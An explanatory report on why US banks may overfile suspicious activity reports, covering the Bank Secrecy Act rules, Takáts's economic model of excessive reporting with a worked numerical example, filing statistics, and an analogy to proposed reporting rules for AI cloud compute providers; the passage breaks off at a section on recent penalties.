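# Defensive overfiling of suspicious activity reports and what it implies for cloud compute reporting

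## How banks report suspicious activity and why they might report too much

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which an American bank tells the Treasury Department that a customer's transaction may involve crime. The duty to file comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law that Congress has amended several times. Banks send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that stores them. Banks, thrifts and credit unions have had to file SARs since 1996, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), a study by GAO, the audit office of Congress. After the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, FinCEN extended the duty to securities and futures firms, money services businesses, casinos and insurers, among others.

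Bankers have long complained that the system pushes them to file reports of little use to anyone. A bank can suffer heavy penalties for failing to report real wrongdoing but risks very little by reporting innocent activity. If this imbalance drives filing, the number of reports grows faster than the information they contain. It is hard to establish whether the imbalance does drive filing in practice, partly because of how banks produce reports internally.

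### From alert to database

Suppose a restaurant owner deposits between $8,000 and $9,500 in cash on six days of one month. Large banks can detect this without a teller noticing, because they run software that compares transactions with fixed rules, the customer's own history or the behavior of similar customers. Federal bank regulators set common standards for examiners through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), whose manual *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* describes typical filters. One catches cash activity between $7,000 and $10,000. Another catches smaller cash transactions, such as $3,000 each, that add up to about $30,000 within 15 days. The restaurant owner's deposits trip the first filter, and the system raises an alert.

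An analyst reviews the alert to judge whether the activity is suspicious. The analyst looks at what the bank knows about the customer (the type of business, its size and the activity the bank expected when it opened the account), reads the account history and may search the internet. Restaurants take in a lot of cash, so a deposit of about $9,000 may simply be a busy day's takings. FFIEC points out that an inheritance or the sale of a house can also trigger an alert. The analyst writes up a conclusion, usually with a recommendation, and a designated officer or a committee decides whether to file.

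The statute behind that decision, section 5318(g) of title 31 of the U.S. Code, only empowers the Treasury Secretary to require reports of suspicious transactions. The working test for banks is in a regulation, 31 CFR 1020.320, published as eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must report a completed or attempted transaction, or a set of them, worth at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

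- the money comes from crime, or the transaction serves to disguise such money or to avoid a reporting requirement;
- the customer designed the transaction to evade the BSA's rules;
- the transaction has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

This is a low bar. "Reason to suspect" covers a bank that had the relevant facts but formed no suspicion. The last ground requires only an oddity that the bank cannot explain, not a theory of any particular crime, and FFIEC reminds banks that confirming the crime is a job for law enforcement. The regulation also lets a bank file voluntarily on any transaction that it believes is relevant to a possible violation of law, including one below $5,000.

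If the bank decides to report the restaurant, it must file within 30 calendar days of the "initial detection" of facts that may justify a report, or within 60 days if it has no suspect to name. For something urgent, such as an ongoing laundering scheme, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. According to FFIEC, the filing period starts when a review leads the bank to conclude that the activity is suspicious, not when the software flags a deposit. The bank therefore has time to consider the case, provided it finishes the review within a reasonable period.

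The report is an electronic form with a written narrative explaining what looked wrong. FinCEN stores it in a database that many law enforcement agencies can search directly. They did so for about 133,000 cases in 2018, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). Agencies may mostly use a given report long after it is filed. An investigator who already has a suspect looks for past reports, which is called search use. A report can also start an investigation, which is called lead use. For example, teams of federal, state and local officials read through the new filings from their area each month. The bank keeps its supporting documents for five years. If the restaurant's deposits continue in the same way, the bank can review the account after 90 days and file a follow-up within 120 days of the previous report.

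Neither the bank nor its staff may tell the restaurant owner, or anyone else involved in the transaction, that a report exists. The bank must refuse to hand it over, even under subpoena, unless the request comes from FinCEN, law enforcement or a supervisor. This secrecy keeps criminals from learning that the authorities have noticed them. It also prevents innocent customers from complaining about needless reports or correcting them, so there are no lawsuits or complaints that outsiders could use to count such mistakes.

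Even a customer who found out about a report would have trouble suing. Under the statute's safe harbor, a bank that reports a possible violation, and any director, officer or employee who does so, "shall not be liable to any person" under federal or state law or under any contract. This protection is broad for ordinary mistaken reports, and it covers voluntary reports as well as compulsory ones. However, Money Laundering News' *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018) describes disagreement among federal courts about its scope, and according to Willkie's *Safe Harbor Provision*, a law firm's guide, some courts protect only reports made in good faith. The safe harbor also does not prevent the government from prosecuting a bank.

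### The other report: cash above $10,000

Public debate often confuses SARs with currency transaction reports (CTRs), which have a fixed trigger: banks must file them on cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not anything looks wrong. SARs have a suspicion trigger, meaning that the duty to file depends on the filer's judgment. The $5,000 threshold only excludes small sums from that judgment.

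FinCEN's analysis, as reported by GAO, found that a proposal to double both thresholds would have cut the number of CTRs banks filed in 2018 by 65 percent, but the number of SARs by only 21 percent. CTRs would have fallen more because the dollar threshold alone determines whether a bank must file one. A complaint that the government collects too many CTRs is therefore about where Congress and the Treasury set that threshold. A bank that files a CTR on a supermarket's weekly takings isn't being defensive, because it has no choice. Banks can file out of caution only with SARs, which also depend on their judgment of what is suspicious.

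The two reports overlap in cases like the restaurant's. Some customers split a large sum of cash into deposits below $10,000 to avoid a CTR. This is called structuring, and it is itself a ground for a SAR. Several deposits just under $10,000 can therefore raise suspicion when a single larger deposit would have led only to a routine CTR. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) summarizes October 2025 guidance from FinCEN and the bank regulators, which says that a bank need not file a SAR solely because transactions fall at or near $10,000. The bank needs some reason to suspect unlawful activity, and an analyst who sees six deposits of around $9,000 still has to decide whether they give one.

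### What a bank risks either way

A bank that closes the restaurant's alert and turns out to be wrong could be fined under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section (31 U.S.C. 5321). The fine for a willful violation is up to $25,000 or the amount of the transaction (capped at $100,000), whichever is greater. The fine for a negligent violation is up to $500, with up to $50,000 more for a pattern of negligence. These amounts, before inflation adjustments, are small for a large bank.

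The potential penalties grow when the violation lies in the bank's procedures, because each day the failure continues counts as a separate violation at each office. At $25,000 a day, a willful failure lasting one year comes to about $9.1 million for a single office and $91 million for ten. Repeat violators can owe more. Directors, officers and employees can also face the civil penalties personally, and a willful violation carries up to five years in prison, or up to ten if it accompanies another federal crime or is part of a larger pattern of illegal activity.

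Suppose instead that the bank reports the restaurant and the owner has done nothing wrong. The same civil and criminal sections contain no penalty for sincerely reporting an innocent customer, and the safe harbor blocks most private claims. The bank still has to pay for the labor, and reporting of suspicious and other activity made up an average of 28 percent of BSA compliance costs in GAO's sample of 11 banks. Repeated reports can also lead a bank to close an account and lose the business. But much of the labor comes before the decision, because the analyst has already done the research when the officer or committee considers the case. Filing then requires only writing and submitting the report, while not filing leaves a small chance that someone will later call the missing report a failure. This gives the bank a reason to file even when its suspicion is weak.

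Bank examiners add to the pressure to file because they can revisit cases that a bank closed without filing. The checklist in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* directs them to sample customer accounts, include decisions not to file in the sample, and determine whether the bank "has failed to identify any reportable suspicious activity." For filed reports, they mainly check that the facts are accurate and that the narrative explains the suspicion. They also check whether decisions to file and not to file were reasonable, so they could in principle object to a needless filing. The checklist has no step for checking whether investigators found the filed reports useful.

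The official guidance is milder than bankers' accounts of examinations. FFIEC calls the filing decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and tells examiners to concentrate on the bank's process. Examiners should not criticize a bank that followed its own procedures and decided not to file, unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. The manual's older text advises banks to record their reasons for not filing, but its opening note defers to the October 2025 guidance. That guidance, as reproduced in America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Issues Frequently Asked Questions to Clarify SAR Requirements*, does not require banks to document such a decision. A compliance officer may still want a record in case an examiner asks about it.

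Penalties also focus on process, at least in form. The large enforcement actions of 2004 and 2005 rested on systemic failures in banks' compliance programs, which GAO found "sometimes included failures to meet SAR filing requirements." A bank's program must include internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. To prove that a program is weak, an agency needs examples, and the best example is a suspicious transaction that the bank didn't report. Under their checklist, examiners likewise use missed activity in the sample to reach a conclusion about the monitoring system. So a banker may reasonably take little comfort from hearing that regulators punish bad systems rather than individual misses, because regulators use the misses to show that the system is bad.

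### What counts as defensive filing

Defensive filing means filing a report mainly to avoid blame or penalties rather than because the filer thinks it useful, and overfiling is the excess volume that results. Bankers whom GAO interviewed for its 2009 study already used the term this way. They said their institutions sometimes filed SARs they thought unnecessary so that examiners would not criticize them for not filing. GAO interviewed the five largest filers and 15 other institutions chosen at random from three size classes of filer. The interviews are decent evidence that defensive filing happens but poor evidence of its extent, and banks have an interest in lighter reporting duties.

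Whether a report is defensive depends on the bank's motive, which the form does not record. A bank that is genuinely uncertain may file exactly the same report. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in ten chance that the restaurant owner is laundering money, and reports the deposits because the stakes seem to justify it. Nine in ten such reports will name innocent people, yet none of them is defensive. A report is defensive only if the bank would not have filed it without the threat of a penalty, and nobody observes what the bank would have done in that case.

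Rising totals do not show whether banks file defensively either. Banks that apply an unchanged standard will file more if fraud grows or their software improves. GAO's interviewees most often attributed the rise in filings between 2000 and 2007 to automated monitoring and public enforcement actions. The effect of enforcement actions is harder to interpret, because penalties may have frightened banks into reporting trivia or made them look properly at customers they had been ignoring. The interviewees described institutions looking more closely at their clients, which is what penalties are meant to achieve, but probably both happened. Federal regulators and some law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no way to determine what portion of the increase, if any, came from defensive filing.

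Law enforcement officials say that a SAR can become useful months or years after a bank files it, once the actions of a suspect or an accomplice come to light. A report on the restaurant, for example, might sit unread until police arrest one of its suppliers. Not every report is worth keeping, but counting all the unread reports on any one date as needless will overstate the waste, by an amount that depends on how long reports stay useful.

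The same question arises for firms that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software, including AI models. Like a bank, such a firm can see who pays and how much they use, but often has to guess the purpose. Proposed rules for AI compute would require providers to check their customers' identities and report some of them to the government. If those rules punished missed reports but not needless ones, a provider's compliance officer would face much the same choice as the banker with the restaurant's file, though this is inferred from banking and has not yet been observed at cloud firms. Much would depend on what triggers a report. A duty to report every customer above a set quantity of computing would leave little to judgment, as with a CTR, while a duty to report customers who seem suspicious would put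 the provider in the position of a bank deciding whether to file a SAR.

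## The economic theory of excessive reporting

A bank that files reports out of fear of penalties will file more of them as the penalties rise. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) argued that this can leave the authorities with less information, because the extra reports make it harder to tell which customers are suspicious. The International Monetary Fund issued a later version as a working paper (Takáts 2007), and the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* published the final article (Takáts 2011). The abstracts of all three versions describe this mechanism and recommend lower fines and a fee for each report.

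### The players and the order of moves

The model has two players, a bank and a government, and a single money transfer that is either laundering or legitimate. The bank wants to maximize its profit. The government wants to maximize social welfare, which laundering reduces and a successful prosecution partly restores. The government commits itself to a fine, and then events happen in this order:

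1. Chance determines whether the transfer is laundering.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring the transfer. If it does, it sees a signal with two possible values, high (suspicious) or low.
3. A bank that has seen the signal decides whether to file a report, which also costs money. A bank that did not monitor cannot report, because it lacks the details that the form requires.
4. The government sees whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate. More effort gives it a better chance of finding the truth, at a cost that rises with the square of the effort.
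5. If the government prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The bank pays for monitoring and reporting but gains nothing when the government convicts a launderer, so without a fine it would do neither. The difficulty is in choosing the size of the fine, and it comes from five assumptions that Takáts makes about the reporting system:

- Communication is coarse. The bank cannot fit everything it knows into a short report, so the government learns only whether the bank filed one.
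- The government fines the bank for missed reports and never for needless ones.
- The bank is always uncertain. Even a transfer with a low signal could turn out to be laundering.
- The bank has two tasks, since it must monitor every transfer in order to report the suspicious ones.
- Nobody can verify later which signal the bank saw.

Under the last assumption, the government can't solve this by fining a bank only when it ignored a high signal. It can't tell a careless bank from an unlucky one, so it has to fine both. Because of the double task, the same fine has to be large enough to make the bank monitor but small enough that it doesn't report everybody.

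The second assumption is close to American practice, since regulators treat missed reports as evidence of weak procedures. The fifth assumption is stricter than reality, because banks keep files on the alerts they review and an examiner can read what the analyst wrote. A file won't record everything the analyst knew, but a well-documented decision not to report gives the bank some defense that it lacks in the model.

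### What a signal tells the bank

Let α be the share of transfers that are laundering and δ the probability that the signal is right. Takáts assumes that α is below one half and δ above one half, so laundering is the less common case and the signal is better than a coin toss. A high signal can come from a launderer, which happens with probability αδ, or from an innocent customer who happens to look suspicious, which happens with probability (1 − α)(1 − δ). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability of laundering after a high signal:

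β₁ = αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)) = αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ)

The same reasoning gives the probability of laundering after a low signal:

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ) = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

β₁ is always larger than β₀, but β₀ is never zero. The bank therefore takes some risk whenever it doesn't file. If I₀ is the probability that the government uncovers laundering in an unreported transfer and F is the fine, not filing costs the bank β × I₀ × F on average. The bank files when this exceeds the cost of a report, c, or in other words when F is greater than c / (β × I₀). Since β has two possible values, there are two critical levels of the fine. Above the lower one the bank reports transfers with a high signal, and above the upper one it reports everything.

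### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 1 percent of transfers are laundering and that the signal is right 90 percent of the time. A report costs the bank $100, which is plausible given FinCEN's estimate, cited by Takáts, that a report takes a compliance officer half an hour to three hours. The government uncovers 5 percent of the laundering that the bank doesn't report. For simplicity, monitoring is free.

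Out of 100,000 transfers, 1,000 are laundering. The signal is high for 900 of these and for 9,900 of the 99,000 legitimate transfers, so the bank sees 10,800 high signals, of which 8.3 percent are laundering. The other 89,200 transfers have a low signal, and 100 of them, or about 0.11 percent, are laundering.

For a high-signal transfer, the critical fine is $100 / (900/10,800 × 0.05), which is $24,000. For a low-signal transfer, it is $100 / (100/89,200 × 0.05), which is $1,784,000.

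| Fine for a missed report | What the bank reports | Reports per 100,000 transfers | Share of reports that are true | Laundering cases reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $24,000 | Nothing | 0 | – | 0 of 1,000 |
| $24,000 to $1,784,000 | High signals only | 10,800 | 8.3% | 900 of 1,000 |
| Above $1,784,000 | Everything | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 of 1,000 |

When the fine passes the upper level, the bank spends $8.92 million on 89,200 more reports. These cover 100 more launderers, at a cost of $89,200 each. This is rational for the bank because the fines it avoids would cost more. But 1 percent of its reports are now true, the same as the share of laundering among all transfers, so the government learns nothing about a transfer from the fact that the bank reported it.

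Most reports in the middle row, more than nine in ten, also name innocent customers, even though the bank files only when its signal is high. A fairly accurate test for something rare can produce mostly false positives, so a low share of true reports does not by itself show that a bank is filing too much.

The number of reports jumps from 10,800 to 100,000 because the signal has only two values. Real analysts see many degrees of suspicion, so a rising fine would presumably lower their threshold for reporting gradually.

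It is also unclear which row of the table describes American banks. The statutory maximum for a single willful violation, $100,000 before inflation adjustments, falls in the middle range. Takáts lists penalties of $24 million to $50 million against three banks, far above the upper level, but regulators imposed penalties of that size for failings across whole compliance programs. A bank will behave as if the fine were very high if it thinks one missed report could expose it to such a case, but not if it expects only the statutory amount.

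### How higher fines can mean fewer prosecutions

The example fixes the government's chance of uncovering unreported laundering at 5 percent. In the full model, the government chooses this chance, and its best choice is proportional to the probability that a transfer is laundering. With the signals in the example, it would investigate a reported transfer about 74 times as intensively as an unreported one. A 5 percent chance for unreported transfers is therefore impossible, because the chance for reported ones would have to exceed 100 percent. A 1 percent chance is possible, and it raises the two critical fines to $120,000 and $8.92 million.

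At that rate, and with a bank that reports only high signals, the government finds the truth about 74 percent of reported transfers and 1 percent of the others. It catches about 670 of the 1,000 launderers. If the bank reports everything, the government no longer knows where to look, so it spreads its effort evenly, finds the truth about 8.9 percent of all transfers and catches about 89 launderers. In both cases it gets to the bottom of 8,920 transfers out of 100,000. (Concentrated effort does cost it more, because of the squared cost.)

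The government also catches about 89 launderers if the fine is so low that the bank doesn't monitor at all. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in tax economics on which revenue rises with the tax rate and then declines. A bank that reports everything is worse for society than one that reports nothing, because the government catches no more launderers and the bank still spends money on monitoring and paperwork. He concludes that officials who are unsure of the right fine should choose a lower one. This advice depends on his extreme case, in which a complete set of reports is no more useful than an empty database.

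The same mechanism could operate wherever someone is penalized for leaving out a warning but not for adding one. Takáts gives the example of product labels. Customers can sue over a danger the manufacturer didn't mention, so manufacturers list every danger and customers stop reading.

Takáts finds American figures from 1996 to 2004 consistent with his model, but results from Italian data are mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, concluded that Italian bankers probably do overfile.

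### Moderate fines and a fee for each report

The first policy result is that fines should be moderate, between the two critical levels. Takáts also suggests a fine-free period for banks with a good reporting record. This would protect them from the government, unlike the existing safe harbor, which protects them from their customers.

A moderate fine that works does not always exist. Monitoring costs money in the full model, and the fine has to make it worthwhile, so the lower critical level rises with its cost. In the example, with the chance of discovery back at 5 percent, a monitoring cost of $50 per transfer raises the lower level from $24,000 to about $135,000. The upper level stays where it is, because a bank that reports everything has paid for monitoring anyway. The two levels meet when monitoring costs $792 per transfer. Beyond that point, any fine large enough to make the bank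 monitor also makes it report everything. The general condition for a workable fine, with m as the cost of monitoring one transfer, is:

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is proportional to c, so cheaper filing makes the problem worse. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $1, the highest workable monitoring cost would fall to $7.92, and any fine above $17,840 would make the bank report everything. Takáts expects technology to have this effect. A more accurate signal reduces the problem. If the signal is right 80 percent of the time instead of 90, the range of workable fines (with free monitoring) shrinks from $24,000–$1,784,000 to $51,500–$794,000, because the bank is less confident that a low-signal customer is innocent.

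This leads to the second policy result, a fee for each report. Suppose the fine is $3 million, so that the bank in the example reports everything. A fee of $100 doubles the cost of a report to $200 and raises the upper critical level to $3,568,000. The bank then stops reporting low-signal transfers but still reports high-signal ones, because failing to report one costs it $12,500 on average. The fee penalizes needless reports without anyone having to decide which ones were needless. This matters because a report can become useful years after the bank filed it.

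Takáts also justifies the fee as a charge for a side effect of filing. Each report slightly dilutes the value of all the others, and the bank that files it doesn't bear this harm, just as a factory doesn't bear the harm from its smoke. A careful bank can't prevent the dilution alone if the authorities receive its reports mixed in with everyone else's. The government could return the fees to the banking industry as a whole without weakening the incentive, although money would still move from banks that file a lot to banks that file little.

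Some governments do link charges to reporting, but mainly to pay for supervision. Canada's financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, has charged the businesses it supervises for its compliance work since April 2024, according to its *Fees Report for 2024–25* (2025). The proposed rules for these charges, the Government of Canada's *Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada Assessment of Expenses Regulations*, based each bank's share on its assets and the number of threshold reports it files. Threshold reports have a fixed trigger, like CTRs in the United States, so a bank can't lower its charge by using better judgment about what to report. Australia's levy depends partly on the volume and value of reported transactions, according to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency.

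The British Treasury came closer to the idea when it designed a levy to fund work against economic crime. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers face new levy to support economic crime drive*, it considered basing the levy on the number of suspicious activity reports but recognized that this might discourage businesses from filing them. It proposed instead to raise the levy by 10% for businesses that had submitted more than 10,000 reports a year on average. A business already well above 10,000 would pay nothing extra for one more report. Takáts wants a fee to discourage reporting, which the Treasury regarded as a danger, and both views are reasonable. A fee discourages weak reports first, but if the fine is small or the fee is large, it discourages good ones as well.

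### Why fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful

The third and least intuitive result is that if laundering becomes more harmful, for example because terrorists start to rely on it, the government should reduce the fine for failing to report it. The pressure on a bank to report is the fine multiplied by the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering. When laundering does more harm, the government investigates more, including transfers that nobody reported. This alone increases the pressure on the bank, so the fine must fall to keep the pressure constant.

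Suppose that, with the signals in the example, the government's best investigation rate for unreported transfers is 0.5 percent. If the harm doubles, the best rate doubles to 1 percent. Both critical fines fall by half, the lower from $240,000 to $120,000 and the higher from $17.84 million to $8.92 million. A bank facing a $10 million fine used to report selectively and will now report everything, even though the fine hasn't changed. Takáts concludes that the higher fines under the USA PATRIOT Act were an understandable mistake.

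This departs from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, the classic source for maximal deterrence. In Becker's argument, criminals respond to both the size and the likelihood of punishment. Catching them is expensive, while a fine only moves money from one party to another, so the state can deter crime cheaply by setting fines as high as possible. Fines are also costless to society in Takáts's model, but the bank that pays them is an honest informant. It has no money laundering of its own to deter, and beyond a certain point larger fines only make its information worse.

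The result depends on how agencies use the additional investigators. If agencies respond to a terrorist attack by assigning all their new investigators to follow up reports, the chance of uncovering unreported laundering stays the same and there is no reason to reduce the fine. Takáts presents his policy results as suggestions for debate because the evidence behind them is scattered.

### Detailed narratives and database searches

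American reports contain a written narrative, so they convey more information than the model assumes. If the narratives were good enough for the government to work out which signal the bank had seen, a bank that reported everything would do much less damage. Officials could pick out the 10,800 strong reports from the 100,000 and investigate as before. The remaining waste would be the $8.92 million that the bank spent on weak reports, plus the cost of sorting the reports.

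In practice, officials have limited time to read the narratives. The bank also has little reason to write them well, since in the model it escapes the fine by filing any report. A clear narrative takes longer to write than a vague one, so the bank isn't indifferent between them. Takáts's assumption that an indifferent player chooses the action that is better for the other player therefore doesn't imply that banks would write honestly. A bank that files defensively may even make a weak case sound stronger, because examiners check whether the narrative explains the suspicion. Dilution should therefore be worst where narratives are formulaic and mildest where an official can tell from the first lines how worried the bank was.

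Database searches are a bigger problem for the theory. The model describes lead use, in which the government uses reports to decide whom to investigate. In search use, the investigator already has a suspect, and the other 99,999 reports hardly hinder the search because it doesn't return them. A report on a low-signal customer can be valuable if the customer later turns out to be a launderer. Under full reporting, searches would find reports on all 1,000 launderers, compared with 900 under selective reporting. American agencies search the database on a large scale, so the claim that excessive reports destroy information can apply to only part of their work.

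Full reporting would still have drawbacks when agencies search the database. If every customer has a report, finding one on a suspect no longer adds to the suspicion, although the account numbers and payment details in it may still help. Searches for common names would return more of the wrong people. The bank would also still spend $89,200 for each additional launderer in the database, and investigators may never look up most of them. When agencies use the reports this way, the main question about overfiling is whether the additional records are worth the expense and the loss of privacy for the innocent people they name.

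### Costs on the filer

In Takáts's model, the government fines the bank only after prosecuting somebody for laundering. Bank examiners can criticize a decision not to file even if nobody has been prosecuted. Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that an examiner will dispute a closed alert, and that a dispute costs the bank more than $100,000 in staff time and remedial work. A $100 report is then cheaper, even when the bank is sure that the customer is innocent. Lower fines for missed laundering would not remove this pressure, so the model may understate the problem in this respect.

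The model also leaves out anything the bank loses by reporting an innocent customer. American banks usually lose little this way, although Takáts mentions the publicity in 2004 about a false report on Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader.

Suppose that each needless report cost the bank $500 in lost business or reputation. The two critical fines in the example would rise from $24,000 to $134,000 and from $1,784,000 to about $10.7 million. The bank would be much less likely to report everything, but a fine of $100,000, which previously led to selective reporting, would now lead to no reports. A penalty for needless reports has nearly the same effect as a fee on every report, because more than nine in ten reports are needless even from a good reporter in this example.

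Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues built a different model in which needless reports can damage the filer's reputation and the filer tries to make as few errors of either kind as possible. The bank weighs the evidence on each customer and files a report when the evidence passes a threshold. Takáts treats laundering as a fixed share of transfers, but in this model potential launderers respond to the risk of a report. They compare the extra profit from laundering with the extra risk of punishment, so deterrence depends on how much more likely a launderer is to be punished than an innocent person. If the bank reports everybody, that difference is zero and the reports deter nobody, which matches Takáts's result for the extreme case.

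The two models differ on what happens short of that extreme. Deterrence is strongest when the bank sets its reporting threshold at the strength of evidence that launderers and innocent customers are equally likely to produce. If 1 percent of transfers are laundering, raising the threshold slightly above that point spares about 99 innocent customers for every additional launderer the bank misses. This reduces total errors but weakens deterrence. A bank that tries only to minimize errors will therefore report too little to deter laundering as well as it could, and some of the reports that critics count as waste may be necessary for deterrence.

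## Filing counts and enforcement cases in the United States

Filings rose after large penalties, as we would expect if penalties make banks report more, but they also rose in nearly every other year since SARs began in 1996. To use the totals as evidence of defensive filing, one has to separate the effect of penalties from the effects of several other changes over the same period.

### Yearly totals

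FinCEN's *The SAR Activity Review* (2008) covers the years to 2007, a FinCEN press release covers 2008 and 2009, and FinCEN's *SAR Stats Technical Bulletin* (2014) gives totals for 2010 to 2013. A second FinCEN bulletin adds 2014. The totals from 2023 onward are also FinCEN's, as reported in Simons's *SARs Report for 2024* (2025) and on a page by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

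| Calendar year | All filers | Banks, thrifts and credit unions | Changes that affect comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 62,473 | 62,388 | Count starts in April and includes some older referral forms |
| 1997 | 81,242 | 81,197 | Casinos' duty to report begins in October |
| 1998 | 97,078 | 96,521 | |
| 1999 | 120,941 | 120,505 | |
| 2000 | 163,184 | 162,720 | |
| 2001 | 204,915 | 203,538 | |
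| 2002 | 281,373 | 273,823 | Money services businesses' duty begins; they use the bank form until October |
| 2003 | 507,217 | 288,343 | Securities and futures firms' duty begins |
| 2004 | 689,414 | 381,671 | |
| 2005 | 919,230 | 522,655 | |
| 2006 | 1,078,894 | 567,080 | Some insurers' duty begins in May |
| 2007 | 1,250,439 | 649,176 | |
| 2008 | 1.29 million | 732,563 | |
| 2009 | 1.28 million | 720,309 | |
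| 2010 | 1,326,372 | – | |
| 2011 | 1,517,520 | – | |
| 2012 | 1,587,763 | 867,990 | FinCEN introduces a single electronic form in March |
| 2013 | 1,640,391 | – | The new form becomes compulsory in April |
| 2014 | 1,726,971 | 927,000 | |
| 2022 | – | 1,827,917 | |
| 2023 | 3,809,823 | – | |
| 2024 | 3,801,691 | about 2.04 million | |
| 2025 | over 4.105 million | over 2.193 million | |

The table has no overall totals for 2015 to 2022, when filings by banks, thrifts and credit unions roughly doubled. In the years with totals, overall filings fell only in 2009 and 2024, both times by less than 1 percent.

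Officials often quote higher numbers. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.3 million SARs for fiscal 2022, 4.6 million for 2023, 4.7 million for 2024 and 4.8 million for 2025. Jim Richards, a former head of financial crime compliance at Wells Fargo, told Simons that the lower series includes only original reports, while the higher one also includes corrections, amendments and follow-up reports on continuing activity, which add an estimated 20 to 22 percent. The 4.1 million for 2025 is therefore probably the better figure to compare with the older totals.

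Much of the early growth came from industries newly required to report. Total filings rose by 80 percent in 2003, and money services businesses, such as money transmitters and sellers of money orders, accounted for about 90 percent of the increase. Some of these businesses had used the bank form the year before, so the bank count for 2002 is a little too high and its growth in 2003 looks too low. From 2000 to 2007, filers other than banks, thrifts and credit unions supplied about 55 percent of the growth. In fiscal 2023, money services businesses still filed nearly 1.5 million of the 4.6 million SARs, compared with about 2.5 million from depository institutions, according to Brasseur (2024).

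A single organization can noticeably change the national figure. The U.S. Postal Service, which sells money orders, filed 138,955 reports in 2007, about twice as many as in 2006. That increase made up roughly 40 percent of the growth in all American SARs that year, so a reader who saw only the total might have attributed the growth to a change in bankers' attitudes.

The electronic form added about forty new types of suspicious activity, and FinCEN treats its data as a new baseline, so comparisons of particular crimes before and after the change are unreliable. Comparisons of total filings are less affected. The total grew by only 3 percent in 2013 and 5 percent in 2014, which suggests that the new form did not itself cause a jump.

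### The penalties of 2004 and 2005

The best-known episode in the debate over defensive filing began with penalties against three banks:

- Riggs Bank received a $25 million civil penalty in 2004 from FinCEN and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. GAO describes the violations as significant and willful. In 2005 the bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges involving repeated and systemic failures in suspicious activity reporting.
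- AmSouth Bank forfeited $40 million in 2004 under an agreement that deferred its prosecution for SAR failures. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve imposed another $10 million for reporting failures and serious weaknesses in its compliance procedures.
- Arab Bank received a $24 million fine in 2005 for failing to file SARs, according to Takáts.

Many of the bankers GAO interviewed said that AmSouth and similar cases had made the industry fear routine criminal investigation for lapses such as an unfiled SAR. Justice Department officials told GAO that this fear was largely misplaced, since a bank with an otherwise effective program would generally not face criminal charges over a one-off violation. But a compliance officer in 2004 could not be sure of that, and filing more reports was an easy precaution.

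Bank filings rose by 32 percent in 2004 and 37 percent in 2005. In a 2005 passage that Takáts quotes, FinCEN predicted that the year's total would far surpass earlier ones. It said banks increasingly believed that the way to avoid scrutiny was to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious," and warned that the agencies using the data would suffer if the trend continued. Total filings did grow that year, by a third.

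The government also tried to calm the banks. According to Takáts, the Justice Department centralized decisions to prosecute banks under the BSA, which people in the industry attributed to the AmSouth case. The OCC deliberately leaked an internal memorandum in which it stressed that it had no zero-tolerance policy. Growth in bank filings then fell to 8.5 percent in 2006.

Banks filing out of fear and then relaxing would produce this pattern, but bank filings had also grown by 35 percent in 2000 and by about 34 percent in 2002 (a figure somewhat inflated by the shared form), before any of the three penalties. The increases of 2004 and 2005 were larger in number of reports but not unusual in percentage terms. Annual totals also can't show how much of the 2004 increase came before that year's penalties.

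By 2009, regulators were less worried about defensive filing. FinCEN and the OCC told GAO that they had each analyzed it and found little evidence of it, while officials at three other regulators called the evidence anecdotal. FinCEN's apparent change of mind may partly reflect its definition of the term. Its officials said that a bank that was unsure and filed a complete and accurate report out of caution had met its obligation and had not filed defensively. Many bankers would call that a defensive report. Federal Reserve officials had a different case in mind, in which a bank files before it finishes investigating because the 30-day deadline is close.

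Representatives of most institutions with few filings told GAO that they sometimes filed defensively, but some of those with many filings said that they generally did not. If both groups were telling the truth, defensive filing could be common among institutions and still account for a modest share of reports, because a few large institutions file so many of them. In 2007, 31 very large banks and thrifts, less than half a percent of the depository institutions that filed, submitted 44 percent of all reports from depository institutions. These answers are self-reports, though, and a large bank may not want to tell a government auditor that it files reports it considers unnecessary.

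### Larger penalties, slower growth

Penalties have since become much larger. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, in orders against TD Bank (dated October 10, 2024), the money services business Brink's Global Services, and a card club. The year's total was over 50 times the civil penalty against Riggs, before adjusting for inflation.

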